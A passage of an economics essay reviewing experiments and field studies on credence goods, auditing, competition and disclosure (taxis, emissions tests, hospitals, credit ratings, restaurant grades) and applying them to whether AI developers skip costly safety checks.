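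Firms then have a growing incentive to use unchecked work, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues therefore call for liability rules that make firms pay for rare but severe harms. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because AI is taking over the routine tasks through which people learn to judge work.

Some of these conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. If production becomes cheaper much faster than checking does, the gap between what AI can produce and what people can check must widen. If firms do not pay for all the harm they cause, some will use unchecked work even when checking it would be better for society. But the assumption that checking remains tied to human time does not hold everywhere. For example, a program can cheaply check the steps of a formal proof. The prediction that AI will transform the global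 economy within 12 to 24 months is a forecast, not a result of the model.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. How much they share has to be measured, since it cannot be derived from a model of incentives. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of flaws. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 4% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But if the second reviewer cannot detect half of the flaws that the first one misses, and catches 80% of the rest, the two together miss 12%.

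A developer that assumed independence would therefore expect only a third as many undetected flaws as it had. The second reviewer would still be useful, because it would catch 40% of the flaws the first one missed. The developer could plant known errors to measure how often both reviewers miss the same ones.

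## Experiments with markets, auditors and races

The models are hard to test in ordinary markets because a researcher usually can't see what the seller did any better than the buyer can. An experimenter can detect cheating if she decides what each buyer needs or takes her own measurements. If she also varies one rule at random and keeps the others fixed, she can tell whether that rule changed the sellers' behaviour.

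Most of these experiments are small. The sellers are usually students or people recruited online, who play for a few euros or pounds and finish within two hours. They have no staff, investors or brand to protect, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might be more or less careful than they are. Experiments with taxi drivers, repair shops and factory auditors are closer to real business.

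### Sixteen versions of one market

Dulleck and colleagues tested the repair model on 936 students, who earned €14 on average. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a 50% chance of needing an expensive service rather than a cheap one, and did not know which. The expensive service cost the seller 6 points and the cheap one 2. A service that met the buyer's need was worth 10 points to him, and one that fell short was worth nothing. Sellers posted a price for each service, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

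An honest trade therefore earned the buyer and seller a combined 6 points on average, compared with 3.2 if they did not trade. If the seller always supplied the cheap service, the trade earned them only 3 points, slightly less than not trading.

The experiment varied four rules. As in the repair model, liability ruled out undertreatment and verifiability ruled out overcharging. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how those sellers had treated anyone else. Under competition, each buyer saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them, instead of being matched with one seller at random.

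The four rules can be combined in 16 ways. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to achieve all the gains from trade. With neither rule and no competition, trade should have stopped. Reputation alone should have made no difference, because everyone knew the sixteenth round was the last.

In the table, trade is the share of buyers who bought something in an average round. Undertreatment is the share of customers needing the expensive service who got the cheap one, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

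| Safeguard | Outcome | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trade | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
| None | Undertreatment | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| None | Efficiency | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Trade | 50% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| Verifiability | Undertreatment | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Verifiability | Efficiency | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
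| Liability | Trade | 82% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Liability | Efficiency | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | Trade | 82% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| Liability and verifiability | Efficiency | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Efficiency was at least 71% in every market with liability and at most 46% in every market without it. Liability also made the service more expensive. In markets with neither reputation nor competition, it raised the average price from 7.1 to 7.8 points, but buyers' average earnings still rose from 1.0 to 2.1 points. Without liability, buyers would have earned more by refusing to trade.

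Buyers were slow to learn this. In the two markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after receiving a sufficient service, compared with 32% after being undertreated. A buyer who needed the cheap service could not discover that the seller would have cheated him if he had needed the expensive one.

Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and increased trade in all four settings, but it did not make sellers more honest overall. Without safeguards, undertreatment was higher with competition, although the difference was not statistically significant. With liability alone, competition reduced sellers' average profit to 1.2 points, less than they would have earned by not trading.

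Reputation increased trade when there were no other safeguards, but it did not reduce undertreatment. It did reduce how often sellers billed for the expensive service after supplying the cheap one, from 88% of cases to 62%. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting because they could recognise sellers.

Verifiability had almost no effect by itself, but it looks more useful in markets where buyers could also choose among sellers they recognised. Participants in those markets achieved 46% of the possible gains with verifiability and 14% without it. The reported pairwise tests do not cover this comparison, but a regression on all the data also links the combination of verifiability and reputation to less undertreatment. Customers who can confirm what a developer did may therefore benefit more if they can also remember it and switch to another developer.

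### Why verifiability failed and liability worked

In theory, verifiability works because sellers choose equal mark-ups. In the market with verifiability alone, only about 4% of the sellers' price lists had equal mark-ups. About 95% gave the seller a higher profit on the cheap service.

Under the most common price list, the cheap service cost 6 points and the expensive one cost 8. The seller gains by undertreating at these prices, because she makes 4 points on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one. The prices still look fair, because an honest seller and her buyer would each earn an average of 3 points.

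Equal mark-ups didn't always produce honest service either. When the cheap service was priced at 4 points and the expensive one at 8, a seller earned 2 points whichever she supplied. A buyer who needed only the cheap service earned 6 points if he got it and 2 if he got the expensive one. Sellers still gave the expensive service to 38% of these buyers.

Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to some sellers' dislike of earning less than their customers. The repair model leaves out this envy, which a seller can act on without losing profit when mark-ups are equal.

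Liability leaves envious sellers fewer ways to hurt buyers. They cannot undertreat, and if billing is unverified, supplying an unnecessary expensive service costs the seller 4 points without reducing the buyer's earnings. When there were no safeguards, sellers' personal motives helped the market. Without reputation or competition, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in all 16 rounds, whereas selfish sellers would have cheated every time.

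Dulleck and colleagues point out that these findings weaken the advice to ask a mechanic for the old part. Similarly, a record that a developer ran a check may be of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it was the right check for the product.

Liability was also much stronger in the laboratory than it is in court. The experiment's rules made undertreatment impossible, so no buyer had to prove anything, wait for a verdict or sue a bankrupt seller. The result shows how well a market can work if sellers cannot escape responsibility for an inadequate service, but not that courts could achieve this for an AI developer.

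### Buyers who always learn the truth

Reputation worked much better in two experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues describe as a special case of their own. The sellers supplied an experience good, because every buyer needed high quality and noticed after the purchase if they had received low quality.

Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that these markets were more efficient when sellers could build a reputation, and more efficient still when they competed. Sellers supplied high quality to attract customers in later rounds. It made no difference whether buyers knew only how a seller had treated them or could see the past choices of every seller.

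Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation had a weaker effect in their own markets because cheating could go unnoticed. A seller who always supplied the cheap service disappointed a buyer half the time, so the chance that a buyer noticed nothing wrong in three purchases in a row was 12.5%. In the invented example of the $10m check, an unchecked release has a serious flaw 5% of the time, so the chance of three releases in a row without one is about 86%.

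The two sets of experiments differed in more than the chance of detection, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only that chance. The comparison fits the reputation models, in which the premium needed to keep a seller honest rises as detection becomes less likely. Pooling buyers' experiences might also matter more for AI models than it did for Huck, Lünser and Tyran's buyers, who each learned the truth from a single purchase.

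### Experts who have to pay for a diagnosis

The sellers in these markets learned for free what each buyer needed, but a developer has to spend money to find out whether a result is sound. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) made diagnosis costly in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants, reported in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*.

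In the experiment, 40% of buyers needed an expensive service, which cost the expert 60 points to provide, and the rest needed one that cost 20. Some experts could choose how accurate their diagnosis was, from a free signal no better than a coin toss to a perfect one that cost 10 points. An expert who gave the cheap service to a buyer who needed the expensive one had to pay that buyer 50 points.

A perfect diagnosis was efficient at these costs, because diagnosing first and then supplying the right service cost an average of 46 points per buyer, including 10 for the diagnosis, compared with 60 for giving everyone the expensive service.

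The expert could still earn more by skipping the diagnosis. At prices of 60 and 100 points, she earned 40 on either service before paying for the diagnosis. If she skipped it and gave everyone the expensive service, she kept all 40 points and never owed compensation, whereas diagnosing perfectly left her with 30. The threat of having to pay compensation could therefore lead a selfish expert to give everyone the expensive service without finding out who needed it.

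Balafoutas and colleagues found that when diagnosis was less accurate, experts provided efficient service less often and buyers were less willing to trade. When insurance covered the buyer's bill, experts invested less in accuracy. But insured buyers traded more often, and this outweighed the poorer service, so insurance increased efficiency overall.

An AI developer that had to pay for failures might respond similarly, by restricting its model for everyone instead of finding out which results are faulty. This could protect customers and third parties, but it would remove useful features, and the developer would know no more about its research than before.

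### Undercover passengers and repair customers

Researchers can also test real sellers by posing as customers. In *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) describe 348 taxi rides that they and their colleagues arranged in Athens. Three researchers made the same trip at almost the same time in separate taxis, each carrying a device that recorded the driver's route. The team could compare the routes and calculate the correct fare for each.

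The three passengers differed in what they seemed to know. One only gave the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but said he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. A Greek visitor might not know the streets of Athens but would probably know the fare rules, which are the same across the country, while a foreigner might know neither.

Drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the local passenger. The detours made up about 5% of the distance and cost less than €1 on average. Drivers charged more than the correct fare on 23% of rides with foreign passengers, but on 6% of rides with Greek passengers. Overcharging added about €3, or roughly 25%, to the price of the ride.

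The drivers thus tended to cheat each passenger on whatever that passenger seemed least able to judge. If developers did the same, a customer who saw a model do well on the tests she can run herself could not conclude that the developer had also been careful with the checks she cannot see.

Drivers in the experiment were also often honest. They charged foreign passengers the correct fare or less on 77% of rides, although they would have kept any extra money and were unlikely to meet the passenger again. But the sums were small, and each driver decided alone. A manager who skips a $10m check saves far more and may share responsibility for the decision with several people.

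Sellers can also be less honest when someone other than the customer pays the bill. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which repair shops charged laptop owners about 80% more if they had insurance. An insured customer has less reason to question the bill, and the repairer may expect this.

Taxi drivers who take detours and garages that inflate bills do too much or charge too much, whereas a developer that skips a check does too little. Henry Schneider's field study of car repair found all three kinds of cheating. Some garages made unnecessary repairs or billed for work they had not done, while others neglected defects that needed urgent attention, which is the closest of the three to skipping a check.

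### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Buyers who cannot judge a product may rely on an outside auditor, but the auditor may have reasons to please the firm being inspected. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure emissions and report them to the state regulator. Because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported excessive pollution risked losing the client.

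The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. These factories no longer chose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some factories, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

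Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for one major air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported many readings just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. It also led the factories to reduce their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

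This experiment is stronger evidence about company behaviour than a game played by students, because these factories and auditors were real businesses with money at stake. It also measured effects over two years instead of 16 short rounds. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed. For example, central payment might achieve little if nobody repeated the measurements.

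The same conflict of interest arises if an AI developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. But two features of the Gujarat experiment may be harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. A technician can check a reported emissions figure by measuring the chimney again, whereas an evaluator can test how carefully an expert reads only indirectly, for example by planting errors. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them if an honest report showed excessive pollution.

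### A two-player race with a £2 prize

None of these experiments included pressure to finish before a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

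A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved her one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points right away, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

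Only a player who won or tied risked losing everything she had earned in the race. Her chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
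|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even at the highest risk, a single unsafe choice against a safe rival raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99, because a player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. If both players always choose unsafe development, each can expect only 7 points. At the two higher risks, the game therefore has the same problem as the invented race between two developers, in which each gains by cutting safety but both end up worse off if they both cut it.

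The main analysis covered 338 people. From the second round onwards, they chose unsafe development about 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would make safer choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in their regressions.

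The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when a player's rival had just made one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In one regression, when both players had just chosen safe development, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, and this increase was barely statistically significant. In a similar regression that left out the player's first choice, the increase was about a quarter and was not significant. In simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

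Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much more cautiously people would have played without one. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the loss in the invented example falls on customers and third parties.

Players also saw each other's choices after every round, while a developer usually can't see whether a rival skipped a check. Hidden choices could make imitation less common, because developers wouldn't know what their rivals had done, or more common, if they assumed their rivals were skipping checks.

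*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven AI language models played the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. In a separate test, another model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A language model's choices in such a game may therefore not reflect an understanding of it.

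## What happened to hidden quality when competition increased

To study how competition affects hidden quality in a real market, researchers need sellers that faced different amounts of competition and a measure of quality that customers did not have. They have found both in emissions testing, hospital care and credit ratings. Unlike in an experiment, nobody assigned competition at random in these markets, so each result may partly reflect other differences between the sellers.

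### Car owners who want a pass

New York State licenses private stations to test car emissions, and most also do repairs. The state fixes the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Car owners want their cars to pass, even though the public needs an accurate test. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station may also lose that owner's repair work. Servicing and repairs on one popular model cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of what repair shops charge is typically gross profit.

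A station can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. This also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough for the computer to check for faults again. The trick works less well on cars built after 2000, because they may take the test with only one indicator unset, while cars built between 1996 and 2000 may have two.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 7% of cars fail, the increase is equivalent to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

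The results suggest that competition matters most where cheating is easy and customers are quick to leave, as would be expected if stations pass these cars by cheating.

| Cars or stations compared | Change in pass rate with each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built from 2001 | About zero |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
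| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less often | No significant change |

Some police departments, universities and utilities run stations that test only their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure competition caused the difference, because stations choose where to open. Neighbouring stations might also teach each other how to cheat, but that would not easily explain why the pass rate rose with the number of rivals for ordinary cars and not for luxury ones.

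Nearby competition had a modest effect. If no station had had a rival nearby, about 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years. Studies of an older type of emissions test, in New York and elsewhere, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was even roughly as common on the newer test, most of it would have happened even without nearby rivals.

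Unlike customers in the reputation models, these car owners benefit from the cheating, so punishment has to come from the state. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010. These audits and consumer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, or about one penalty for every 40 audits.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used more reliable emissions data than laboratory tests provide. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured partly by the number of similar models available to buyers.

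### Hospitals that competed on price and waiting times

In 1991, the British government divided the National Health Service (NHS) into buyers and sellers of hospital care. Local health authorities bought care for their residents, and public hospitals competed for the contracts. The two sides could negotiate over price and quality, but the authorities had very little information about quality beyond waiting times.

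*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) used the death rate among heart-attack patients to measure hospital quality that buyers could not see. It followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and measured competition by the number of other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. The government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. If hospitals with many neighbours did worse only while the government promoted competition, then competition is a more likely cause than some lasting feature of their location.

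Competition shortened waiting times but raised heart-attack deaths. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut quality where nobody measured it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when an employer rewards only some of an employee's tasks. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare reported that the decline in quality more than offset a 7% gain from better technology.

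*Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), a simpler study, found a weaker version of the same result. It averaged each hospital's death rate over 1995–98 and found slightly higher rates where hospitals had more rivals. Comparing hospitals over a single period can mislead, because those with many neighbours are mostly in cities and may treat sicker patients. Indeed, in 2003, years after the government had turned against competition, heart-attack death rates were still higher in areas with more competing hospitals.

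The 2008 study is less open to this objection because it followed hospitals through changes in policy. But other changes during the 1990s might have affected city hospitals more than rural ones, and the study's estimate of the effect of competition could include the effects of those changes.

### The same health service with fixed prices

The government reintroduced competition in 2006 under different rules. Family doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals. The government also set a price for almost every procedure, so a hospital earned more by treating more patients but could not attract them by charging less. A new booking system showed patients the waiting time at each hospital, and from 2007 a website published infection rates and death rates adjusted for risk.

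Fixed prices encourage quality if patients respond to it and the price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. Suppose a hospital earns £1,000 more from each extra patient than it spends treating them, and better nursing would cost £1m a year. The improvement might attract 500 more patients a year and lose the hospital £500,000 if patients have nowhere else to go, but attract 1,500 and earn it £500,000 if they can choose freely. Under the 1990s rules, a hospital could instead save the £1m, offer lower prices and win contracts from buyers who could not see the worse nursing.

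In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) studied what happened to hospital quality. They measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares of patients. The index is 10,000 where one hospital treats everyone and 2,500 where four hospitals have equal shares. A good hospital may attract so many patients that its area looks concentrated, so they calculated the shares from factors such as distance and patients' illnesses instead of using the actual ones.

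Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper then compared how death rates changed between 2003 and 2007 in more and less concentrated areas. In the 2011 working-paper version of their study, which covers 162 hospitals, areas with 10% lower concentration had a 2.46% lower death rate among heart-attack patients after the reform. On average, 13.2% of these patients died in hospital within 28 days, so the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients also went home sooner in less concentrated areas, and hospital spending did not rise significantly.

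Heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version.

Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, because ambulances take them to the nearest one. Treating heart attacks better therefore attracts few extra patients. The improvement was probably a side effect of better care or management throughout the hospital, since heart-attack patients rely on many of the same staff and equipment as other patients. A 2015 study described by the American Economic Association found that English hospitals facing more competition tended to have better management.

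Gaynor and colleagues ran the same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that hospitals in competitive areas were already improving faster. Cooper and colleagues also studied the reform and found an effect of similar size. But both studies used routine hospital records, so they could share the same errors.

A comment published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, criticised both for relying on these records. Its author questioned whether the records identify heart attacks reliably and whether the adjustments fully account for how ill patients were, and thought the benefit of competition was marginal at best.

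The study also cannot separate the effects of several changes the government made at once: giving patients a choice of hospital, fixing prices, publishing more information and letting successful hospitals keep their surpluses. Publishing death rates is unlikely to explain much of the improvement by itself, because the website for them opened only in 2007, the last year of the comparison.

### Ratings paid for by the companies they judge

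A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to repay its debts. Most agencies charge the company issuing the debt (the issuer) and let investors read the rating for free. Issuers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply. Some early agencies charged investors instead, but they struggled to stop subscribers from passing ratings on. The change to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying.

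Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in transport by air, water, road and pipeline.

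*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as risky ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer ("investment grade") where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

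Companies' accounts predicted default at least as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that default was not already harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn also repeated the analysis using the growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 market shares, which later changes in ratings could not have influenced.

Issuers in this market had little chance to shop around for a flattering rating, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn therefore think competition probably reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Their explanation is closer to Kranton's prediction than to Hörner's, although investors did not pay the agencies and so could not punish a careless one by withholding fees.

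Economists still disagree about the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reexamined it using a different method to account for why Fitch grew faster in some industries, and found no evidence that Fitch's market share inflated ratings. The effect may also depend on which competitor gains share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

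Han Xia (2014) studied competition from Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay. After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative. Investors could now compare S&P's rating with one from an agency that had less reason to please the company. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to rate. If it chose companies that investors had begun to worry about, S&P might have looked at them more carefully anyway.

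Becker and Milbourn contrast credit ratings with stock analysts' forecasts, which another study found were better where analysts faced more competition. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the issuer has to repay it.

They also mention a study of agencies that rate insurance companies, in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings more informative. Competition may therefore help when it ends a monopoly but do harm when it increases further, as in one of Bar-Isaac's numerical examples. But the two rating studies cover different markets and measure quality differently, so they provide little support for a general rule.

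Even the people who rely on ratings may not want them to be accurate. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the view that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Investors who already own a bond, for example, lose money when an agency downgrades it. Paying evaluators from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove pressure by issuers but not by investors.

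### Airlines short of money

Competition can also affect hidden quality by leaving firms with less money. Passengers can compare fares and departure times but cannot see how carefully an airline maintains its aircraft. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of American airlines found that lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents, particularly at smaller airlines.

An airline in financial trouble might postpone maintenance because doing so saves money now and may never cause an accident. But bad management may make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, in which case extra money alone would not make it safer.

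The study is useful as a warning about any firm that is running out of money, including an AI developer with few competitors. It does not show that competition causes accidents, because profits can also fall from expensive fuel or a recession, and an airline with many rivals can still be profitable.

### How the market for AI models compares

Competition harmed quality in New York's emissions tests and improved it in England's hospitals after 2006. Both had fixed prices, so fixed prices did not determine which effect competition had. They seem to have led providers to compete on whatever else customers wanted, which was a pass for car owners and good care for patients.

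| Market | Who set prices | What attracted business | Hidden quality as competition increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The state | A pass | Less accurate tests |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hospitals and local authorities | Low prices and short waits | More heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | The government | Care that patients preferred | Fewer heart-attack deaths |
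| Corporate credit ratings | The agencies | High ratings | Less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |

For checks that protect customers, the market for AI models is most like the English hospital market of the 1990s. Developers set their own prices, and customers can compare price, speed and benchmark scores but not how carefully a developer checked its research. In the invented example, a developer that skipped the $10m check could use the savings to offer each of 10,000 business customers a $1,000 discount, and the customers would not notice that the check was missing.

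Fixing prices would prevent the discount, but the developer could keep the $10m or spend it on a faster model. English hospitals probably improved because patients could move to those that offered better care, and improvements made for those patients also helped people with heart attacks. Similarly, a developer trying to make its model more reliable in daily use might hire better reviewers, who would also catch flaws that customers never see. A check that only looks for rare dangers would benefit less.

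Emissions testing is a closer comparison for checks that protect third parties but make the product worse for the customer. Suppose a check finds that criminals could misuse a model, and the developer responds by making the model refuse more requests, including some legitimate ones. If the refusals interrupt a customer's work, that customer may prefer a developer that never ran the check. More competition could then worsen underinvestment in these checks, even if every customer knew exactly what each developer had done.

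The evidence from credit ratings is most relevant to outside evaluators of AI research. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, having more evaluators gives them more chances to find a lenient one. The improvement in S&P's ratings suggests that an evaluator paid by someone other than the developer could make the others more careful, if it had enough information to reach its own judgement. Egan-Jones could use companies' published accounts, but an evaluator of AI research would usually need the developer's permission to see its records.

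Competition affects hidden quality less, for better or worse, when customers rarely switch. Extra rivals did not significantly change how often inspection stations passed luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to go elsewhere. Businesses that have built their software around one AI developer's model may behave more like these car owners than like patients choosing a hospital.

Publishing data on hidden quality later helps buyers only if the data are clear enough to guide a choice. An average English hospital treated about 360 heart-attack patients a year and, at the average death rate, could expect 48 of them to die. A hospital with a death rate 10% higher could expect 52 deaths, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about six, so patients would need several years of figures to tell the two hospitals apart. An AI developer has far fewer releases than a hospital has patients,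 so customers would learn more from records of its checks than from a list of its failures.

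## What happened when hidden defects were exposed or rules changed

English patients could learn little from a hospital's yearly death rate because chance affected it so much. A letter grade is easier to read. In 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Supporters of disclosure have often cited the results, but economists now disagree about whether the grades made anyone healthier.

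### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the scores. In November 1997, a television station used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted for grade cards. From January 1998, a restaurant that scored 90 or more out of 100 received an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Restaurants had to display their cards only in cities that adopted the rule, and many cities took months to do so.

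In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but the county changed its scoring method twice in that time. After allowing for these changes, they estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

Sales records suggest that restaurants made the effort because the cards tied their revenue to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

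Some of the higher scores probably came from lenient inspectors. Scores had previously formed a smooth curve, but once the cards arrived, many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked small violations to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. Evaluators of AI research might do the same if a developer would lose its certificate over one more fault.

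Scores also rose, by 3.25 points, where restaurants could choose whether to display their card. In theory, voluntary disclosure can work as well as a legal requirement, through a process economists call unravelling. Restaurants with an A display it, so customers assume the rest have a B or worse. Those with a B then display it to avoid being mistaken for those with a C. Jin and Leslie caution that their result does not prove unravelling, because restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

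Customers do not seem to have penalised restaurants for not displaying their grades either. Where display was voluntary, changes in revenue did not differ significantly between restaurants with different grades. News reports had emphasised that display was compulsory, so customers may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. An AI developer could also stay silent about a skipped check and lose little business if its customers did not know there was anything to disclose.

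### Did the grades prevent illness?

Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In their full analysis, which also used other digestive illnesses as a comparison, they attributed a 20% reduction to compulsory display.

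*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used records from a much longer period and found that an epidemic had distorted the comparison. Salmonella infections in southern California had peaked around 1994, and contaminated eggs from one large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region. In 1998 alone, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

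Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of southern California, where no county introduced grading during the study period, and found almost the same apparent effect. They also found that the original model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect of compulsory display by about a third. When they also compared Los Angeles only with the rest of southern California, the effect disappeared.

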